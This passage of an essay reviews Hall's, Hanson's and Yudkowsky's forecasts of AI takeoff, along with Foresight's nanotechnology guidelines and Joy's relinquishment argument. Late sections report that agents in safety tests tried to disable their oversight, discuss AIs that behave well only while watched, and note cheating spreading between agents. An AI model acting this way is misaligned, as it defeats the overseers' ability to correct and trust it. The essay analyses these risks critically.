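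### Hanson: a doubling in weeks

By the time Hall wrote, Hanson had decided that one technology could meet his strict conditions. About two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, so a machine that could do human work would affect the whole economy. He expected such machines to be scanned copies of human brains, run on computers. Owners could make new workers as fast as they could make hardware, and the cost of a worker would fall with the cost of computing. A growing economy would also put more effort into improving computers, so they would improve faster.

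Hanson wrote that the doubling time might fall from about 15 years to "somewhere from a week to a month". But dividing 15 years by the factors he gives, 60 to 250, yields a range of about three weeks to three months. The shorter range probably comes from his earlier model, in which the industrial doubling time is 6.3 years. Dividing that by 60 to 250 gives between nine days and five and a half weeks.

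Hanson and Hall disagree about whether the next jump should resemble the earlier ones or be much smaller. They also disagree about nanotechnology, since Hanson thought even a radical version would only cut the cost of capital for manufacturing, which was under a tenth of US output. Hall based the new doubling time on the current pace of computing, but Hanson expected that pace to quicken. Hall conceded in the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3* that cheap artificial researchers would speed up progress in hardware. This makes his one-year doubling time look more like a minimum growth rate than a best guess, at least if bottlenecks do not limit progress.

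Brain copying is the part of Hanson's forecast that has held up worst. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that machine learning has advanced much faster than brain copying, and that the AI researcher Paul Christiano has taken over as the leading defender of a gradual takeoff. However, Hanson's argument about growth requires only a cheap substitute for human labour, whether or not it began as a brain scan.

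### Yudkowsky: a mind that improves itself

Hall's third essay argued against the idea that a powerful AI could appear overnight by rewriting itself. He estimated that about 30,000 Americans worked in fields related to cognitive science. Hall argued that one human-level AI would add almost nothing to their efforts, so it would do better to work as an accountant and buy improved hardware and software with its salary. It might get better at designing chips, but Intel would also improve. An AI that developed everything itself would fall steadily behind the market.

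He then imagined the most favourable case, in which all 30,000 researchers resign and spend their salaries on running 30,000 AIs that can do their jobs. Hardware improves at its usual rate and software improves about as fast. After ten years the AIs do the work of 5 billion people. Hall called this an upper bound and put the growth at about 300% a year, but his totals give 233% (a 3.3-fold increase each year). Even this upper bound is a doubling every seven months, and it applies to AI research, not to the whole economy.

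In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky (2008) had already attacked the assumption that hardware and software would keep improving at their usual rates. Moore's Law, the steady doubling in what computer chips can do, describes progress made by human researchers whose brains stay the same. He argued that it would be very odd if the curve kept its shape once the improving computers were doing the research. An AI that improves its own methods of self-improvement should either run out of improvements quickly or "go FOOM", his term for an explosive rise. A soft, or gradual, takeoff would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

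A reader objected in the comments that compound growth can have any rate, fast or slow. To compare the two positions, suppose that an AI's ability y improves at the rate dy/dt = m·yᵖ, where p measures how strongly ability feeds back into further improvement. If p is exactly 1, ability doubles at regular intervals, as in Hall's forecast. Suppose also that the initial pace is one doubling a year. With p at 1.5, ability reaches infinity in about three years. With p at 0.5, it rises only about twentyfold in ten years, compared with a thousandfold under steady doubling. Yudkowsky is right that most values of p give something other than steady growth. But with p at 1.05 the runaway takes about 29 years, and for much of that time it would look like a soft takeoff. The range of p that produces a soft takeoff is therefore narrow, but wider than he suggested. Yudkowsky later named "returns on cognitive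 reinvestment" as the key issue, which roughly corresponds to the value of p.

He also gave reasons to expect sudden jumps in AI ability. Human brains are only a few times larger than those of chimpanzees, yet no team of chimpanzees can do what one human does. A slowly improving AI might take over badly defended computers, or rent many, and so increase its hardware thousands of times. He expected the main break from gradual progress to come when an AI could do AI theory as well as human researchers.

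Hall disagreed about what makes a mind better. In the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 5*, he distinguished the intelligence of individuals, which is fairly stable, from the accumulated knowledge of the scientific community, which keeps growing. He thought a self-improving AI would resemble the scientific community, only faster. On a graph of human knowledge as it would have grown without AI, the curve would stay the same and AI would "just change the dates on the x-axis". This is less reassuring than Hall meant it to be. He imagined a machine with the minds of 100,000 very able people running a hundred times faster than ours. If it did a century of research in a year, people at the time would hardly care that humans could eventually have done the same.

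Hall and Yudkowsky disagree about whether an AI gains most from trading with everyone else or from improving itself. Hanson sided with Hall, although he expected much faster growth. In Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, he cited Douglas Engelbart, whose team built tools to help it build better tools and in 1968 demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team lost most of its funding a few years later and never came close to dominating anything. Hanson argued that useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community.

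Events since then have supported both sides. AI companies depend on the market as heavily as Hall expected. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) puts the cost of a one-gigawatt AI campus at about $41 billion, and projects that the 2026 capital spending of five large technology companies will exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time. But Hall had also argued that if programming were easy for machines, programmers would already have assistants that made them drastically more productive. In 2009 they had no such assistants, but AI now writes most of the leading laboratories' code, so that evidence no longer supports him.

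### Hall's dates against the record

Hall often gave dates for his forecasts, and they are not all consistent. Most come from his fourth "Singularity" essay for the Foresight Institute and from the second early-retirement post.

| Forecast | Hall's date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery of AI's "secret trick", how to make a mind that learns | 2010s | Largely right |
| "Real" AI | About 2019; elsewhere, software by 2029 at the latest | First date too early, second still open |
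| Robots that learn new tasks as people do | 2020s | Behind software, with three years left |
| "Significant economic pressure" from AI | Beginning by 2030 | Early in investment, slight in productivity |
| Most AIs more intelligent than most people, and cheaper | About 2030 | True of some kinds of work |
| "Robot Einsteins" | Not until after 2030 | Too late for mathematics |
| Molecular nanotechnology | About 2029; elsewhere, 2030 or even 2040 | A few reactions on a cold surface |
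| World growth of 70% to 100% a year | A shift of about a decade in the 2020s, 2030s or 2040s | No sign yet |

Hall's two nanotechnology dates come from different posts. In a Foresight Institute post on nanotechnology and AI, he followed his "futurist's intuition" and put nanotechnology a decade after AI. In the fourth essay, he reasoned that a well-funded effort might produce early laboratory prototypes in ten years, but that nobody would fund one, so 2030 or 2040 was more likely. The later dates look more plausible, though even they may be optimistic. The forecasts for 2030 are also in tension. Machines could surpass most people before any machine matches Einstein, but if their costs halve every year, the gap between the two should be short.

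His best forecast was about learning. In the 2010s, deep learning replaced hand-written rules in most of AI, and in 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It is debatable whether this was the "secret trick", because Hall wanted a mind that extends itself, and most systems learn mainly before anyone uses them. He was too cautious about genius. AI has solved several famous open problems in mathematics, and in November 2026 a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Hall expected the 2020s to have both cheap, narrow AIs, such as maids and chauffeurs, and somewhat more expensive ones that learn and innovate, with the narrow ones the great majority at first. AI that learns and innovates has instead arrived before a robot maid that can cope with any home.

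Robots are harder to copy than software. According to Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, a company can run millions of copies of an AI as soon as it has trained it, while even perfect humanoid robots would take years to manufacture in those numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the economists in a forecasting survey published in 2026 gave an average probability of 14% to a "rapid" scenario for 2030. In that scenario, robots can find their way around any home and do tasks there, and AI has the skills of a very good chief executive.

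The economic pressure has come mainly through spending. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that building AI data centres in the United States will take an average of 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than the railways or electrification took. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates that the construction had raised US GDP by only about 0.3% by November, because much of the equipment is imported. Adding the stock market boom brings the gain to about 0.6%. He used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy, which he says is only one way to make the estimate, and left out any productivity gains, calling the evidence for them "debatable and not large". In *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...* (November 2026), the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year before. But Carollo, Crane and colleagues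 (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, think the recent pickup in productivity probably has causes that predate generative AI. They also found that memory chip prices had climbed as data centres bought up the supply, which is the kind of bottleneck Hall described.

### What growth figures would favour each view

This is all compatible with Hall's forecast, since he allowed the shift to start as late as the 2040s. But it shows that very capable AI can exist for a while without much effect on growth, which a reader of his essays would hardly expect.

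The same survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, gives figures for the slow view. The median respondent in each of five groups, including economists and employees of AI companies, expected US growth of 2.5% a year. In the "rapid" scenario, economists expected about 3.5%, which would double the economy in twenty years. If AI can do most human jobs and growth still stays between 2.5% and 3.5% for a decade or more, the economists who stress bottlenecks are right and Hall is badly wrong.

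World growth above 10% a year, sustained and still rising, would favour Hall or Hanson, and the speed of the rise would distinguish between their forecasts. If growth climbed from Hall's 5% to 100% over ten years, increasing by the same proportion each year, it would reach about 12% in the third year and 22% in the fifth. In the more gradual of Hanson's two cases, the economy is already doubling annually three years after the first unusual figures, and it might grow a millionfold in the next two years.

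Economic growth figures are a poor test of Yudkowsky's view, because an AI could improve itself enormously inside one company before the company sold anything that statisticians would count. A better measure is how long each generation of AI takes to produce a markedly better one. If that interval keeps shrinking towards weeks while the number of researchers and chips stays about the same, ordinary GDP figures would not be reassuring.

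## How powerful technologies should be managed

Fast growth is good only if people survive the technologies that drive it. Long before Hall became president, Foresight had adopted a policy of developing these technologies openly and building limits into the machines, because a ban would push the work underground or abroad. Hall broadly agreed, and in 2009 he also suggested that a well-made AI might look after us.

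### Limits built into the machines

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler argued that commercial and military competition would eventually produce any technology that gave its owners a large advantage. According to the Foresight Institute's history, he thought local prohibitions would not stop people from abusing such technologies, so he looked for ways to make development safer. Researchers would do dangerous experiments in sealed laboratories. A large consortium would develop the core technology in the open, so outsiders would have less reason to suspect preparations for war. "Fact forums" would examine disputed technical claims before impartial but knowledgeable juries, so that policymakers could at least start from the same facts.

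He also proposed restricted assemblers. Foresight Institute's *Safety, accidents and abuse*, a chapter of a 1991 book that Drexler wrote with Christine Peterson and Gayle Pergamit, explains how they would work. Regulators would divide molecular machines into experimental devices and approved products. Once a device passed inspection, special-purpose machines could make it cheaply for everyone, but neither the product nor the machine that made it could copy itself. Most people would get what they wanted legally, so an underground workshop would have few customers.

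This partly conflicts with Hall's economics, because a restricted assembler lacks autogeny, the property he expected to drive growth. Rapid growth would still be possible if licensed organisations let their own factories multiply, but it would depend on those organisations.

The 1991 chapter treats deliberate abuse as a much greater worry than accidents. It argues that an industrial replicator would work best on special chemicals, just as a car that runs on petrol is easier to design and breaks down less often than one that forages for fuel in the forest. A replicator that needs chemicals not found in nature cannot spread in the wild. On abuse, the chapter warns that a manufacturer might go from a working weapons prototype to mass production in days, and it calls the prospect of a nanotechnology arms race "terrifying".

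Foresight turned these ideas into guidelines, starting with a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999. Foresight Institute's *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000) announced the first public version that June. The main technical rules in an early version from the Foresight Institute are:

- Artificial replicators must be unable to copy themselves in a natural environment. Designers can make them depend on an artificial fuel or "vitamin", or on instructions broadcast from outside.
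- Designers should encrypt a replicator's blueprint so that any copying error scrambles all of it. A slightly altered copy then fails to work, which prevents the machines from evolving.
- Devices should have termination dates, and replicating systems should leave records that investigators can trace.
- Anyone may have the end products unless they threaten global security, but only developers who accept the guidelines should get the means to develop new ones.

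The guidelines were voluntary, modeled on the US National Institutes of Health's rules for recombinant DNA, which privately funded biologists followed although they didn't have to. In 2004 the Foresight Institute recast the guidelines as scorecards so that researchers, companies and governments could rate themselves from 0 to 5 on each rule. In that version, the institute also told developers to design molecular manufacturing systems without self-replicating machines, since Drexler and Phoenix had just argued that such machines were unnecessary.

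*Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006) added active defences, which would act like an immune system against people who ignored the rules. Jacobstein admitted that a sophisticated adversary could get around most guidelines, and that open discussion of long-term risks and regulation had made acceptance difficult. Nobody knows how well the technical rules would work, because nobody has built a molecular replicator to test them on.

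None of these versions endorsed a treaty, on the grounds that a ban that was 99.99% effective would leave development to the 0.01% who ignored it. This is a good argument if a small group of outlaws can develop the technology alone. It is much weaker if the technology needs a large industry, because a ban would then slow the outlaws too, and even a delay could be valuable. Molecular manufacturing has so far seemed to need such an industry. The most advanced AI seems to as well, since it requires data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars and are hard to hide.

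### Joy's case for giving some things up

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, thought safeguards like these were naive. In his *Wired* essay *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) argued that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics differ from earlier dangerous technologies because their products can copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Nuclear weapons also required rare materials and closely guarded information, whereas a small group might need only knowledge to misuse the new technologies.

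Joy then considered the alternatives. Moving into space would leave most people behind, and the travellers might take their problems with them. Drexler had proposed an "active shield" of defensive nanomachines, but Joy thought it might attack the biosphere it was meant to protect, much as an immune system can attack the body. That left *relinquishment*, which meant limiting the development of overly dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His precedent was the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons, followed by the international conventions of 1972 and 1993 on biological and chemical weapons. He expected relinquishment to involve inspections on an unprecedented scale, a code of conduct for scientists, and some loss of privacy and commercial secrecy. According to the National Academies' *Emerging Technologies and Ethical Issues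 in Engineering* (2004), the environmentalist Bill McKibben and the political theorist Francis Fukuyama joined Joy in calling for a moratorium.

Joy and Foresight agreed that knowledge spreads easily and that the raw materials would be common. Foresight concluded that bans would fail, while Joy concluded that society had to stop before the knowledge existed, because nobody could take it back afterwards. They disagreed mainly about whether enough people would obey a ban.

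Joy's precedent gives mixed evidence on that. Jacobstein pointed out that large-scale violations of the biological weapons treaty began almost at once, and the Soviet Union did run an enormous secret programme. But the American renunciation held, and Foresight's own early guidelines suggested that moral repugnance might have slowed the development and use of biological weapons. Joy was at least partly right about shields. The 2006 guidelines concede that attackers might turn a defensive system against its owners, and can only recommend several layers of protection and constant improvement. Joy also took part in a discussion of the guidelines in May 2000, where he suggested that developers should have to carry insurance. The later scorecards include insurance discounts for those who comply.

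Six years later, Hall (2006) answered Joy in *Is AI Near a Takeoff Point?*, concentrating on a passage Joy had quoted from Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber. Kaczynski thought that intelligent machines would either make their own decisions or remain under human control, probably that of a small elite. Hall replied that the US government was already a counterexample. It consists largely of rules, and sets of rules are programs, so he called it "a giant computer program—with guns". No individual controls it, yet millions of voters influence it. He estimated that governments killed more than 200 million people in the twentieth century, and argued that the great majority died under governments controlled by one person or a small group. He concluded that a well-designed system could be more moral than the people in it. In his view, individual AIs would not each have to answer to the public, as long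 as they were supervised by systems that did.

This is a good reply to Kaczynski, because it describes a kind of human control that he overlooked. But it doesn't answer Joy's main worry, that a few people with the right knowledge could release something that copies itself. A government responsive to millions of voters might still fail to catch them in time. Hall mentioned engineered plagues and gray goo when he summarised Joy's essay but never returned to them.

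### Giving the children an adult

By 2009 Hall was more willing to grant the critics' point. In his Foresight Institute post *Nanotech and AI*, he wrote that "neo-luddites" compare giving humanity a powerful new technology to giving children loaded guns, with some truth. He thought nuclear power could have supplied clean energy for everyone, but politics had instead produced enough weapons to destroy us all. He blamed the neo-luddites for part of the missing energy. Nanotechnology could go the same way and leave a world of "nano-weapons but no nanofactories". Children lost in a wood full of wolves and bears might still be better off with guns, but he thought it "a tough call". If people built AI right, they would have a new option, which was to give the children "an adult".

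Hall had described how an AI might grow up in the 2006 essay. Young children, he wrote, lie, cheat and steal as much as they can get away with. They improve because they find that they can't get away with it, and because they imitate their parents and high-status peers. He also used the idea of an *evolutionarily stable strategy*, a way of behaving that rival strategies can't displace once it is common. In a small community where everyone watches everyone, honesty is a better strategy than pretending to be honest, because pretending takes effort and the pretender may be caught. So he wanted people to create that kind of environment for AI. This argument treats AIs as children, but three years later Hall treated AI as the adult, and he never explained how anyone would know that an AI had matured.

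Hall saw that the upbringing might go wrong. Ray Kurzweil had proposed modelling machine intelligence on the human brain so that it would have human values from the start. In The Futurist's *Runaway Artificial Intelligence?* (2006), Hall called this the prudent course but thought companies would probably find a shortcut. He wrote that they already made decisions with software that no manager understood, and that it was "a very short step" to software that made more profitable decisions than the managers did. In the longer essay, he added that companies would probably program such systems to compete first and worry about ethics later, if at all, and that a system able to modify itself would probably get around fixed rules.

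Despite this warning, Hall proposed very little regulation in these essays, and his treatment of climate change suggests why. In *What Foresight is about*, written for the Foresight Institute, he assumed climate change would cost 5% of the world economy in 2100. That is the difference between growing at 3.04% and 2.99% a year for a century, and it would make our grandchildren 19 times richer than we are instead of 20 times. He thought even this loss would look trivial if nanotechnology arrived in 2050. In his view, there could eventually be 10 billion times as much machinery as in 2009, far too much to run on fossil fuels, so market forces would make it clean and efficient without any help from policy.

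Hall's arithmetic is right, but his example leaves out a lot. He supported the 5% by comparing GDP in two scenarios from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, one with heavy use of fossil fuels and one with mostly other energy. The scenarios make different assumptions about technology and growth, and their GDP figures do not subtract climate damage, so the gap between them does not measure that damage. A world average also does not show how losses are distributed. A family that loses its farm in 2060 gains nothing from the wealth of other people's grandchildren. Finally, the calculation assumes that growth continues. It works for a loss that makes people slightly less rich, but a disaster that ended growth, such as the ones Joy feared, would lower the growth rate by far more than a twentieth of a percentage point.

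### Who checks the adult?

Hall's argument for an AI guardian has a gap at the condition "if we build it right". People can safely hand power to an AI only if it already has good values and they can verify this. Otherwise, the guardian is another dangerous technology, and one that can make its own decisions about whom to harm. Parents who hire a babysitter can ask for references and come home early, but similar safeguards may not work for an AI. One that behaves well only while it is weak and closely watched would pass the same tests as a trustworthy one, and it might be too powerful to dismiss by the time the difference showed.

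Developers cannot yet rely on AI agents to behave well even under observation. In safety tests, some agents have tried to switch off the mechanisms that oversee them. Such tests are artificial and give little idea of how often agents would do this in ordinary work, but the results are a problem for Hall's theory of moral learning, in which honesty is advantageous because somebody is always watching.

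Hall's other mechanism, imitation, is only as good as the examples the learner has. He noted in *Is AI Near a Takeoff Point?* that children adapt to whatever moral climate they grow up in, from "inner-city anarchy" to the respectability of a small Victorian town. An AI that learned from other AIs, or from companies that put competition first, might pick up their faults along with their skills, and those faults would make it a poor guardian.

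Anthropic, which makes some of the most capable models, does not yet treat them as adults. *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, generally puts safety ahead of ethics when the two conflict. Safety here means not undermining appropriate human oversight during the present phase of AI development. Anthropic's reason is that current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. This is almost the same as the objection to Hall, although the reference to a present phase leaves room for more trust later.

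How much trust an AI needs depends on its job, and Hall's metaphor is vague about what the adult should do. An adult who warns the children about a bear has much less power than one who decides where they will live. People can check a warning, and they can ignore an adviser that is often wrong. In 2006, Hall wanted publicly accountable systems to supervise AI, and he would probably have been content with an adviser of this kind. His 2009 post suggests a larger role, which would be unwise to give an AI until people can verify that it deserves that much trust.

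### Foresight after Hall

AI is now a large part of the Foresight Institute's work. In a mid-2025 newsletter, the institute said it gave out $5 million a year to improve the chances that advanced AI goes well. It asked for projects in 39 areas, including computer security, AI tools for research and forecasting, ways for many AI systems to interact safely, and brain technology that might help people work with AGI or compete against it. Its quick grants for molecular nanotechnology were around $10,000 each.

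In 2026 the Foresight Institute was also offering grants, office space and computing power at two centres, in San Francisco and Berlin, because, according to its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, AI risks concentrating computing power, talent and decisions in too few hands. In 2025 Allison Duettmann, then Foresight's chief executive, had argued that most scenarios in which AGI comes soon end with one dominant power, either AI companies working closely with a government or a single AI that escapes control. She thought researchers had neglected "multipolar" scenarios, in which many AIs and institutions hold power and limit one another. Some reference pages still list her as chief executive, but in November 2026 Foresight's staff page listed her as a director and Peterson, who had handed the presidency to Hall in 2009, as interim president.

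Much of this continues the older policy. Foresight still prefers building safer technology to banning it, and the chapter "Multipolar Active Shields", in its *Defend Against Physical Threats*, takes up a decentralised form of Drexler's shield. The dislike of concentrated power would also have suited Hall in 2006, when he praised a government that no small group controls. The clearest difference is over Hall's adult. *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, by Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, opens with James Madison's remark that if angels governed men, a government would need no controls. Hall's adult would have to be such an angel, whereas his successors would rather have many AIs that check one another, so that nobody has to prove that any one of them is good.

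This avoids the hardest part of the verification problem, but it needs AIs whose faults are fairly independent. Vaid's experiments are discouraging because cheating spread easily from agent to agent. Foresight funds work on using AI to prevent collusion, but in those experiments cheating could spread without collusion, since an agent only had to see what a neighbour had done.
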